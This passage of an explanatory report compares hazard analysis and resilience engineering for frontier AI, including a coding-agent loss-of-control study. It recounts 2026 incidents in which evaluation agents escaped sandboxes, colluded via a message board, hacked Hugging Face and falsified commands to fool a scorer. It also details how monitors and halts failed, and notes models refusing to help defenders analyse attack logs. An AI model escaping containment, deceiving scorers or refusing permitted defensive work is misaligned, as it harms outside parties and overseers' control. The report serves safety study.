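A regulator can test the control for any hazard on the hospital's list, for example by entering a dangerous dose to see whether the software blocks it. Readiness for an unlisted hazard is much harder to inspect. The regulator can count the pharmacists on call, but only a test or a real accident will show whether they notice something unfamiliar and respond well.

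Some general measures are easier to check. Dulac and colleagues point out that a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking. People need to get off a sinking ship whatever the cause, and an inspector can check the lifeboats by counting the seats and timing a launch. An AI company can likewise show that it can shut a model down, but a shutdown will not fix every failure, and someone has to realise that it is needed.

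Hazard-specific measures are therefore easier to verify, but that does not prove that analysing hazards lowers accident rates. Carson-Stevens, Donaldson and Sheikh (2018), in *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, write that relatively few evaluations show convincing reductions in harm, despite major investment in patient safety. *Learning does not just happen*, which favours resilience, reports that adverse events have affected a steady 5–10% of hospital patients for two decades. A steady rate could hide some progress if hospitals now treat sicker patients. *Can patient involvement improve patient safety?* reports a randomised trial on 33 British wards, in which staff planned improvements using patients' reports of safety concerns and good experiences. The trial found no significant effect after six or twelve months.

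Cooper says that decades of research support the traditional methods, but he accepts that some of it "leaves much to be desired" and that numerous British safety regulations have not reduced deaths as intended. *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)* (Lawton, 2018) argues against dismissing Safety-I just because organisations often stray from its principles when they apply it. Poor application is not enough reason to dismiss resilience engineering either. These hospital studies do not test FMEA or STPA, and the comparisons of those methods in the previous section counted the problems analysts found, not the accidents the methods prevented.

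Researchers can test a safety measure more easily when the harm it addresses is common, and this matters more than which approach the measure comes from. Verhagen and colleagues cite a Michigan project that reduced bloodstream infections from catheters in intensive care units by using checklists and supply carts. Although that project targeted a specific hazard and rapid response teams deal with almost any emergency, researchers could evaluate both because infections and cardiac arrests are common enough to count.

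It is much harder to measure whether a safety programme reduces rare accidents. Suppose a hospital typically has one fatal dosing error every ten years, and a programme of either kind halves that rate. Researchers would need to follow about 100 hospitals with the programme and 100 without it for five years to have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would expect roughly 25 deaths in the first group and 50 in the second. Far fewer than 200 companies build frontier AI, and regulators would act before 75 catastrophes had occurred.

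For frontier AI, a regulator would have to rely mostly on tests. It could ask outsiders to design faults, keep them secret from the staff who must respond, and measure how long the staff take to notice each fault and how long they take to act. The results would be better evidence than a questionnaire or a rehearsed drill, but they would cover only surprises the outsiders could imagine and cause safely.

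## Both kinds of method applied to an AI coding agent

In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues applied two methods of hazard analysis and one from resilience engineering to the same generic company, whose engineers use a coding agent that writes software and runs commands on the company's own systems. Their study came closer to examining a frontier AI company than the studies of hazard lists and hospital safety programmes, which did not examine one.

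This kind of internal use begins before most outsiders know a model exists. Frontier AI companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control in this setting as a state in which people can no longer reliably restrict, check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. A company could reach that state through slow reviews and outdated rules, even if the agent had no hostile aims.

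The researchers built their model without access to a real company, using public documents, mainly the safety frameworks, risk reports and model descriptions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish. They assumed substantial protections: the company restricts what agents can do, monitors their work, has people review code before adding it to the shared codebase, and lets staff report odd behaviour. They then looked for risks that would remain.

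They set aside numerical risk models because they had no reliable inputs for them. Analysts of cyberattacks have decades of data and a standard breakdown of the steps attackers take. For loss of control, there is no agreed breakdown, there has been no catastrophic case from which to estimate a frequency, and tests of how often a model tends to misbehave are still too immature to supply probabilities.

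The researchers decided against fault trees because these trace an accident back to failed components and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They rejected FMEA because it focuses on individual components. They did not run either method, so their study cannot show what FMEA would have missed. Sulaman and colleagues ran both FMEA and STPA on the same car system and found that the two methods revealed similar types of hazard.

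### Gaps in the published rules

The first method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), comes from a 2015 MIT thesis by Fleming. Analysts use it early in a project to examine a written plan of who will control what and what information they will receive. AI companies do not publish such a plan, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the public documents and applicable laws.

The researchers turned the plan into a table of 21 control relationships, involving 15 controllers that range from automated monitors to an executive safety officer. Wherever the documents left out who acts or what feedback that controller gets, they recorded the information as missing. This first pass produced about 50 items. Some are questions about controls the documents do describe, such as whether a human review about 30 minutes after an interaction ends is soon enough for a fast-working agent.

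The clearest absences concern responsibility. The documents name nobody to do four things:

- keep the rules on what the agent may access up to date
- assess catastrophic risk from internal use
- pause or restrict a model when confidence in it drops
- report safety incidents to the regulator

The documents also describe tools that enforce limits, such as a list of permitted commands, but don't specify who writes them. Suppose a company's reviewers grant the agent one extra permission a week, each for a good reason. After a year, the agent has 52 extra permissions, and no one has judged them as a whole.

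The researchers also found that the safety officer may authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, while nobody has matching authority to narrow its use. Their table weakens this claim, because in one row the same officer can restrict the scope of deployment. The gap seems to be narrower, in that the documents name nobody to pause a model already in use. The table also lists no feedback for either of the officer's decisions, so an outsider cannot tell what would alert the officer that restrictions are needed.

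A company may have filled any of these roles without saying so publicly. The researchers designed a second pass to check each requirement against outside research, investigative reporting and whistleblowers' accounts, and to label it evidenced, violated or unknown. They do not report how many requirements got each label, so the 50 items are better evidence of what outsiders cannot verify than of what companies fail to do.

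Information can be hard to use even when it is published. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, a 2026 paper on registers that list algorithms in use, reports that many people struggle to understand what the registers contain. It uses STPA to map who governs those algorithms.

### From a hazard to a late halt

For their STPA, Carlucci and colleagues simplified the company to three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. They concentrated on two of their six losses, the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control. They derived 22 unsafe control actions from eight hazards and seven control actions.

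One chain starts from the hazard that safeguards do not match the deployed model's capabilities or autonomy. The researchers wrote three constraints for it:

1. Safeguards must match or exceed the model's capabilities and autonomy at all times.
2. If they do not, the company must detect the mismatch, then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.
3. If losses have occurred, the company must halt the model, audit what it did and repair the harm. It may restart the model only after validating the safeguards.

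The third constraint requires a halt, and the safety team can order one. STPA's categories of unsafe action led the researchers to consider a halt that comes too late, after the agent has already produced harmful output. They linked this to four general causes:

- The team recognises the danger, but the company's approval procedure takes too long.
- The warning is late or never reaches the team.
- The warning is there, but the team overlooks it among routine messages.
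- Other automated systems have already used the harmful output when the halt takes effect.

A faster switch would do little about any of these. Suppose the agent starts a four-hour task and makes a harmful change after ten minutes. If monitoring begins when the session ends, and a person sees the warning 30 minutes later, the change will be 4 hours and 20 minutes old before anyone starts deciding what to do. Another of the researchers' constraints addresses this delay by requiring the company to slow the agent, or hold back its output, until oversight catches up.

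The chain also shows how traceability can fail. The researchers list a separate hazard for an agent that works faster than people can detect and intervene. A late halt is an obvious example, but they did not label it with that hazard. A reviewer who followed the labels from the hazard would therefore miss the late halt. However, an outsider can find this mistake because the labels exist.

Mylius had described a similar delay in 2025, in which a security team detects an agent's attempt to send out confidential code but leaves the agent running so that it can finish important research. The team believes closer monitoring will be enough, and lacks the authority to overrule research leaders who want the work done. Senior leaders do not appear in the three-controller model, so Carlucci and colleagues could not analyse their commands directly. They did list the personal or organisational downsides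 of acting as a reason someone might never order a halt. Carlucci and colleagues built on Mylius's work and thank him for comments, so the two studies are not independent.

### How working controls can weaken

The researchers used FRAM to look for harm that could arise without any control failing outright. They modelled six functions: providing computing infrastructure, setting policies, an engineer using the agent, the agent writing and running code, the company reviewing the code and adding it to the codebase, and monitors checking the agent's activity. The researchers then considered what would happen if several functions were simultaneously at the edge of what staff find acceptable, and arrived at four patterns.

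In the first, controls drift together. Staff allow exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep review requirements the same while the agent submits more code. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and reduce the safety margin. Suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of dangerous changes, so that one in 1,000 gets past all three. If each check drifts until it misses 20%, eight in 1,000 get past, an eightfold increase for the company even though each team's misses have only doubled.

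The drift gets worse as submissions increase. If reviewers have a total of 40 hours a week and weekly submissions rise from 200 to 600, the average review time falls from 12 minutes to 4.

The second pattern occurs suddenly, when a company upgrades the model overnight but its monitoring is still calibrated to the old one. This could happen if engineers get access to the new model before the company has finished testing it or updating the monitors.

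The third pattern develops over months, as agent-written code becomes the standard for judging new code. The agent reads the existing codebase before each new task, and the company uses the codebase's tests and documentation to judge whether new code looks normal. If the agent often handles errors badly and wrote many of those tests, they may pass code with the same fault.

In the fourth pattern, the agent's explanation sways the reviewer. The explanation arrives with the code, so the reviewer reads it first and tends to confirm that the code does what the agent intended instead of judging the code independently. The researchers think this would affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time. A company could test this by planting errors in the code, showing the explanations to only half its reviewers, and comparing how many errors each half catches.

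Carlucci and colleagues also discarded some patterns. One, in which information leaked as a side effect of other work, was unrealistic given the protections they had assumed. Another, about deteriorating control infrastructure, was a matter of ordinary software quality management. Publishing these rejections helps readers judge the method, because it shows that FRAM can suggest dangers that analysts reject on closer examination.

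### What each method added

The table compares the main findings. A dash means that the researchers report no close equivalent.

| Problem | STECA | STPA | FRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and permissions go out of date | The documents name nobody to maintain them | An engineer leaves the agent with permissions it does not need | Permissions, monitoring and review weaken together |
| People respond too late | A 30-minute wait for review may be too long | The halt comes after the harm | The monitor's warning may come after the company has accepted the code |
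| The agent affects the standards used to judge it | – | The researchers list this as a hazard | Agent-written code slowly becomes the standard |
| Nobody has clear authority to pause a model | The documents name no owner | – | – |
| A mistaken halt makes staff less willing to order or obey the next one | – | The researchers list this as a cause | – |

The researchers labelled each FRAM pattern with hazards from the STPA list. The labels cover six of the eight hazards, and the researchers didn't have to add any hazards to the list. FRAM therefore added ways that known hazards can arise, which gives some support to Leveson's view that a short list of hazards can cover many causes. But a constraint on a hazard protects people only while someone enforces it, and the drift pattern describes how enforcement weakens.

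The STPA and FRAM results overlap more than the researchers' discussion suggests. The general causes they list under STPA include trusting the agent too much because it has done well before, and ignoring warnings after many harmless ones. Both resemble parts of the FRAM patterns. FRAM's clearest addition is that several controls can weaken at once for the same reasons, which an analyst examining one command at a time could easily miss.

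The STPA also gives a reason to fund general measures. One of its eight hazards is that the company comes to depend on the agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier version. The matching constraint requires that the company be able to do either at any time. A company that insists on tracing every protection to a hazard could therefore fund shutdown and recovery measures without knowing which emergency would require them. US nuclear regulators took a similar approach with portable pumps.

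Carlucci and colleagues recommend using STECA first, STPA second and FRAM last, so that each analysis can inform the next. They have not tested this order, because they ran all three in parallel.

### From hazards to enforceable rules

Some findings from STPA can become rules that software enforces. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. In their example, treatment for a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to colleagues.

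The researchers listed what the user and the other attendees value, such as privacy and prompt notice, and treated violating any of these as a possible loss. They then wrote two rules for software outside the agent to enforce. An email must not include anything private to anyone other than its recipient, and every change to an event must lead directly to one email to each attendee. The user decides unclear cases.

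Doshi and colleagues tested the rules on a formal model, with a program that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is strong evidence about the model, but the researchers had not yet built the software for a real agent. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, since the rule would not block the appointment's title if someone had marked it as public.

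They chose an agent with a narrow job because the requirements for a general-purpose one are hard to state precisely. A coding agent's work is much more varied. Software could still hold back the agent's code until the monitor has finished, which would deal with late warnings, but no simple rule can detect when a reviewer trusts an explanation too much.

### How far to trust the findings

The main weakness of the coding-agent study is that the researchers saw only work as imagined, while FRAM is meant for work as done. *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems*, for example, uses a FRAM model built from 28 observations of wound care to inform the design of an assistive robot. Carlucci and colleagues had no comparable observations, so their patterns are plausible hypotheses. They accept that only a company's own operating data could confirm whether its controls are drifting.

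Other analysts might have produced a different list. The researchers acknowledge that drawing boundaries, choosing losses and grouping scenarios all involve judgement. When the two hospital teams analysed the same antibiotics, only 17 of the 83 failures they identified appeared on both lists. Nobody has repeated the coding-agent study with a second team. The same team ran all three methods, so the agreement between the methods is weak confirmation.

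*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) raises a related worry, that an analysis is valid only within the scope its analysts choose, and that adding detail within that scope makes it easier to assume a system is safe because it passed. The STPA here produced about 250 detailed scenarios, but they all come from a diagram with three controllers, so their number doesn't show that the analysis covers hazards outside that diagram.

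A language model wrote the first versions of those scenarios. A separate instance of the model grouped them into general causes, and the final table lists 35. A language model also suggested connections and patterns for the FRAM analysis. The researchers checked the scenarios and describe the results as candidates rather than a complete list.

There are two reasons for that caution. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell, Sujan and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM on their own, and neither applied systems thinking or followed up on its earlier answers. Newer models may do better, but even a good draft might anchor the engineer who starts from it, a risk that *The Competence Shadow* (2026) considers. The fourth FRAM pattern describes the same effect in code reviewers, and anchoring could also have influenced the people who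 checked the 250 scenarios.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted analysis tool to address this kind of problem. The hazards it identifies include the tool emailing a report while errors remain unresolved and the tool's guiding principles changing between runs.

Carlucci and colleagues give no probabilities and do not rank their findings, because they had no data on how often anything happens. A company with money to fix only three of the 35 causes would have to choose them using its own records of incidents, monitoring and reviews.

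FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best. The researchers acknowledge that an agent would break this assumption if it deliberately adapted its behaviour to avoid detection. The STPA is less restricted here, since its list of causes includes false or fabricated feedback. The researchers also had to drop FRAM's usual assumption that technology varies little, because the agent's output varies as much as a person's but arrives much faster.

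### What companies would disclose

Governance gaps such as a missing owner are fairly easy to close on paper. A company can publish a description of its controls, who is responsible for each and what feedback they receive. Drift is harder to show because a description of a control may stay accurate while the control gets weaker. Carlucci and colleagues therefore want regulators to consider requiring regular operating figures, which current AI laws generally do not. These would include:

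- the share of agent activity that monitoring covers
- the time from an alert to an intervention
- the amount of agent-written code compared with the reviewers' capacity
- the quality of a sample of reviews
- the number and age of exceptions to permissions and other restrictions

Some of these figures could help an attacker, so the researchers propose two levels of disclosure. The public would see totals or redacted figures in safety reports. A designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or an outside firm under contract, would receive the full data in confidence.

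The figures would give an auditor information that neither a list of hazards nor a staff questionnaire provides. If code submissions tripled in six months while the number of reviewers stayed the same, the auditor could raise the problem before any harm occurred. Other figures could mislead. A company that removed its noisiest monitoring rules might report a shorter time from alert to intervention because it had fewer alerts to handle. The auditor would also need to know how many dangerous changes raised no alert, and could estimate this by planting harmless test errors and counting how many the monitors and reviewers miss.

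## The Hugging Face incident of 2026 as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI models for hacking ability when the models, without being told to, left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a long account of who noticed what and when, so the incident offers a rare chance to compare hazard analysis and resilience engineering on a real failure at a frontier AI company.

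In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent is given software with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the test in *sandboxes*, which are isolated virtual computers, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up on them, and many looked for ways to cheat.

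Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

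The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems, and copied some private data and four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

### Who noticed, and when

The table follows OpenAI's account.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | No known response |
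| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an internal team sees this and some of the message-board activity | The leaders who later handle the July outage do not learn of the board |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert about suspicious network activity | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy use by agents knocks out a shared internal service | OpenAI opens a security incident, blocks the weaknesses it has found and rebuilds the service |
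| July 7–8 | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board | OpenAI has just resumed the evaluations |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | No response |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown attacker | OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A security tool flags unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigates and starts stopping the evaluations |
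| July 20–21 | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were involved, and announces this publicly the next day |

OpenAI's investigators later found that the first trace was a file agents had written to the shared service on April 20, before the first message. But the late-May sighting, about six weeks before the attack, is the earliest time a person is known to have seen something wrong. The June alert came two weeks before the attack, and the outage less than a week before.

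### Which parts people had foreseen

OpenAI had foreseen that a model might escape its sandbox, since the sandboxes existed to prevent that. The company lists uncontrolled network activity among the risks its controls addressed. It had also studied cheating by AI systems for a decade. The specific software flaws were new, but security engineers assume any large system has flaws they have not found.

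Cooperation between agents is harder to classify. OpenAI knew its models could cooperate, because it trains them to work together through an official tool, but it had not expected agents with separate tasks to find each other and pool their work. OpenAI says the wider implications of the message board were "not yet understood" when it first appeared. Other people had at least considered the general danger, since the AI-FMEA method described earlier includes harmful behaviour by groups of agents. In the terms used here, the cooperation led in an unexpected way to a hazard that OpenAI had already listed.

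Sharing discoveries was still important because it raises the odds of an escape. Suppose an escape takes three discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. A single agent makes all three one time in a million. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that any of them escapes is about 0.12%. If they share what they find, they need only one agent to make each discovery, and the chance that they escape is more than 99.99%. Real discoveries are not independent, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone. An analyst who assessed each agent separately would have greatly underestimated the danger.

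The alert of July 19 flagged unusual account activity, which companies watch for mainly because criminals steal passwords. It came from a hazard-specific measure in ordinary computer security, not from a tool that looks for escaped or cooperating AI, and it happened to work against this other kind of danger. The detection was also partly luck, because the alert was triggered by a separate attempt on OpenAI's own systems, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face.

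### A known hazard with weak controls

A hazard analyst could argue that OpenAI had identified the danger but failed to control it. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could use a shared service that did, and many workloads used the same login details for that service. An analyst who started from the hazard of a test model affecting outside systems would have followed every connection out of the sandbox and seen how much depended on this one. The standard remedy is to cut such connections completely for dangerous work. OpenAI removed the service from this environment after discovering the attack.

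OpenAI also had safeguards that it did not use on these evaluations. One was software, already running elsewhere, that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Another was the set of instructions and controls in its public products, which in later experiments could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. Anyone who checked which protections covered each hazard in each setting could have seen that OpenAI guarded against this danger much less in its research than in its products.

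The improvement might not have been enough by itself, since it took only one agent to start the message board. If the number of agents joining the board had also fallen a hundredfold, 12 would still have joined.

The failed repair of July 5 also fits this argument. Responders addressed particular failure modes by blocking the weaknesses they had found. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and within about a day agents were back on the internet by another route. Under Carlucci and colleagues' rule, a halted model may restart only after the company validates its safeguards, which would have meant testing whether agents could get out by any route. Even so, a quick test might have misled OpenAI, because three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed.

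Full isolation would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents needed some path to the internet. But they also gained administrator access inside OpenAI's own network, and disconnecting that network from the internet would not have prevented this. Isolation is also hard to guarantee. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. When OpenAI later set its strongest models to attack its improved containment, they found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Those tests let the company look for gaps before a model in training used them, but they also show how hard it is to list every way out.

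The argument about weak controls mostly leaves out the people involved. OpenAI's staff saw the containment fail in May, and the company was still relying on it in July.

### Signals that did not lead to action

A resilience engineer would want to explain that delay. OpenAI assumed that isolated agents were working on separate problems in the evaluation. One team had seen otherwise, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant. They therefore treated the outage as a compromise of one service, repaired that service and carried on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's report as a series of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

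OpenAI accepts much of this criticism. It says some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. It also says agents can misbehave in ways that fit neither its safety nor its security categories, so specialists from several teams may have to interpret the behaviour. A security engineer might recognise an intrusion but miss what it implies about a model's training, and an alignment researcher might do the reverse.

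The delay was especially harmful because the models were still learning. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, and that serious unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs for the model that led the attack. If a hospital is slow to investigate odd drafts, more patients are exposed in the meantime, but a developer that is slow to investigate odd behaviour in training may also reinforce it.

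However, lost information does not explain the response to the June 27 alert. The responders traced the network activity to an evaluation in which agents were using a message board and moving through the internal network. They had the main facts, and on-call staff still advised that the run could continue. Perhaps the activity seemed normal because the evaluation was a test of hacking. Better communication might have brought in someone who judged the facts differently, but a rule for when to stop would have helped more directly. Someone has to write such a rule with a danger in mind. In STPA, failing to order a halt is an unsafe control action, which analysts look for in advance.

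Watchful staff also need records they can trust. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another to try to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI says the tampering it observed did not affect the logs its monitors use, and that it found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. Staff could not assume those logs would stay intact if a model were trying to hide from them.

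Hugging Face's response is a better example of adaptive capacity. According to Tom's Hardware, the company first tried to analyse the attack logs with two of Anthropic's models, but both refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, which had no such restriction. Anthropic's restrictions were a hazard-specific measure against criminal hacking, and here they hindered the defenders. Hugging Face could continue the analysis because it had an alternative model and staff who were free to use it.

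### The limits of hindsight

Each argument fits the incident easily, which is a reason for caution. After almost any accident, an investigator can find a constraint someone should have enforced and a signal someone should have acted on.

Staff saw the warnings among other alerts, which made them harder to pick out than they are now, and OpenAI has not said how many alerts there were. If the company had 200 similar alerts a month and nearly all were harmless, stopping an evaluation for each would have been very expensive. If it had only two, letting the June run continue is much harder to defend. It also matters how common sightings like the one in late May were, because researchers who train new models often see odd behaviour.

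Most of the account also comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues mainly studied the agents' behaviour between July 7 and July 13. Their scope did not include OpenAI's response or planned fixes, and they did not check the company's report. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, because there was too much material for three people to read.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But by the time it made this estimate, the company had used the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the estimate is a poor guide to how quickly they would catch something unfamiliar. A fairer test of hazard analysis would need a list of hazards that OpenAI had written before May, and the company has not published one for this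 environment.

### What OpenAI changed

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), so not all of the changes are lessons from that incident.

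OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the protections the company now uses from training to release. The table sorts the main changes since July.

| Measure | Type | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter isolation, including offline training of frontier models | Specific | It answers a named danger, that a model reaches systems outside its environment |
| Training models to stop at impossible tasks and to distrust unauthorised instructions | Specific | It answers behaviour seen in the incident |
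| Wider monitoring of models' reasoning and actions | Mostly specific | The monitors look for listed behaviours such as data theft, sabotage and deception |
| A rule that staff pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | General | Staff can act before they know what has gone wrong |
| Pauses in training, in August and from September 20 to October 1 | General | They give staff time to investigate and repair, whatever the cause |
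| A central halt within 35 seconds of the order | General | It stops a model's output for any reason |

The 30-minute rule is the clearest answer to the mistake of June 27, when the evaluation continued because nobody had established that it needed to stop. Under the rule, an evaluation should stop unless somebody can establish that the alert is false. But the general measures still rely on specific ones to trigger them. The rule applies to the most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, so someone has to define those boundaries first, and a danger that triggers no alert will not start the 30 minutes.

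OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it monitors. Offline training covers only part of a model's life. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese report on the November document, explains that once employees start using a model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. From then on, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on monitoring and on how well it has trained the model.

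### A second escape

The new measures were tested on September 20, when an internal research model working on a training task bypassed OpenAI's network restrictions and sent a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

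Isolation had therefore failed again, two months after OpenAI began strengthening it, but detection was far faster. In July, 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that exposed them. This time, most of the delay came after the alert. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking. In October, it said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

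OpenAI also built a faster way to stop its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt the output of any model in the company's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to do so. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) connects the system to the alert that failed to stop a run. The system acts on the computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no way to stop. If Control Room breaks down, it stops the models' output, which is how Gruetzemacher recommends that a circuit breaker fail.

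With this halt, staff could have ended the September run in under 19 minutes instead of about 168, if they had decided at once. OpenAI is working on cutting the 35 seconds to zero, which would reduce that shorter time by about 3%. Noticing in half the time would reduce it by about 40%, a much larger saving, as with the wrong doses earlier. In July, the halt would have made almost no difference before the 19th, because nobody was trying to use it.

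Halting a model also does not undo what it has already done. On July 19, agents from a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping every agent in the first attack would not have prevented this unless someone had also removed what they left behind. Hugging Face still had to replace its stolen passwords and keys.

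### Similar incidents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another case from that year. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks showed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. Keeping the trial small limited the harm from hazards nobody had listed, and the company could then add them to its list.

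Other incidents went unreported for longer. TechSpot reports that in June an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government site for Medicare statistics. The authorities learned of it only in September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records.

Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, according to TechSpot. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* says Meta has reported a model reaching real organisations during evaluations too. Days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue without one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

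These disclosures show that the problem is not confined to one company's network, but they cannot show how often models escape, because companies may not notice or report every case. Planned Obsolescence, a blog on which one of the outside investigators wrote about the Hugging Face incident, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Any developer that tests models for hacking ability can now list escape and cooperation between agents as dangers before the test begins.

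## What AI companies and regulators now require

Current rules for frontier AI mostly follow the logic of hazard analysis. Companies name dangers in advance, test each new model for the abilities that would make those dangers serious, and add protections when those abilities reach a set level. Measures that aren't tied to a specific danger play a smaller part, although laws and recent incidents have led to more of them.

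### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which risks it assesses and what it does when a model reaches a given level of capability. METR introduced the idea in 2023. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds.

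The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three domains: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each domain, OpenAI works out how a model could contribute to severe harm and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it can give people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. OpenAI must have strong enough safeguards before it releases a High model. It must also have them while developing a Critical model, even if it never plans to release the model.

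Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers five domains, including harmful manipulation and misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend). The company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each capability threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause harm in one of those ways. Each safeguard therefore traces back to a named danger, as a constraint does in STPA, a hazard analysis method. But if nobody foresees a way a model could cause harm, the company has no threshold for it and no reason to test for it.

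Companies revise their lists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records new thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. The same month, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer suited the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

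### Why developers use thresholds

Thresholds give developers something to test. There is no agreed test for whether a model is safe, but a company can measure whether a model finds and exploits unknown software flaws without help. OpenAI had warned that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, describes how the company gathered more evidence and concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so, and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

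Thresholds also let a company delay paying for an expensive safeguard until evidence shows that a model needs it. OpenAI's new monitoring is expensive because it samples every token (a small piece of text that a model reads or writes), so running it on models too weak to do much harm would waste money. The imaginary hospital might similarly pay for a second pharmacist's check only once its AI model can place orders by itself.

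These are good reasons to use thresholds for known dangers, as long as the tests work.

### When a test misses a capability

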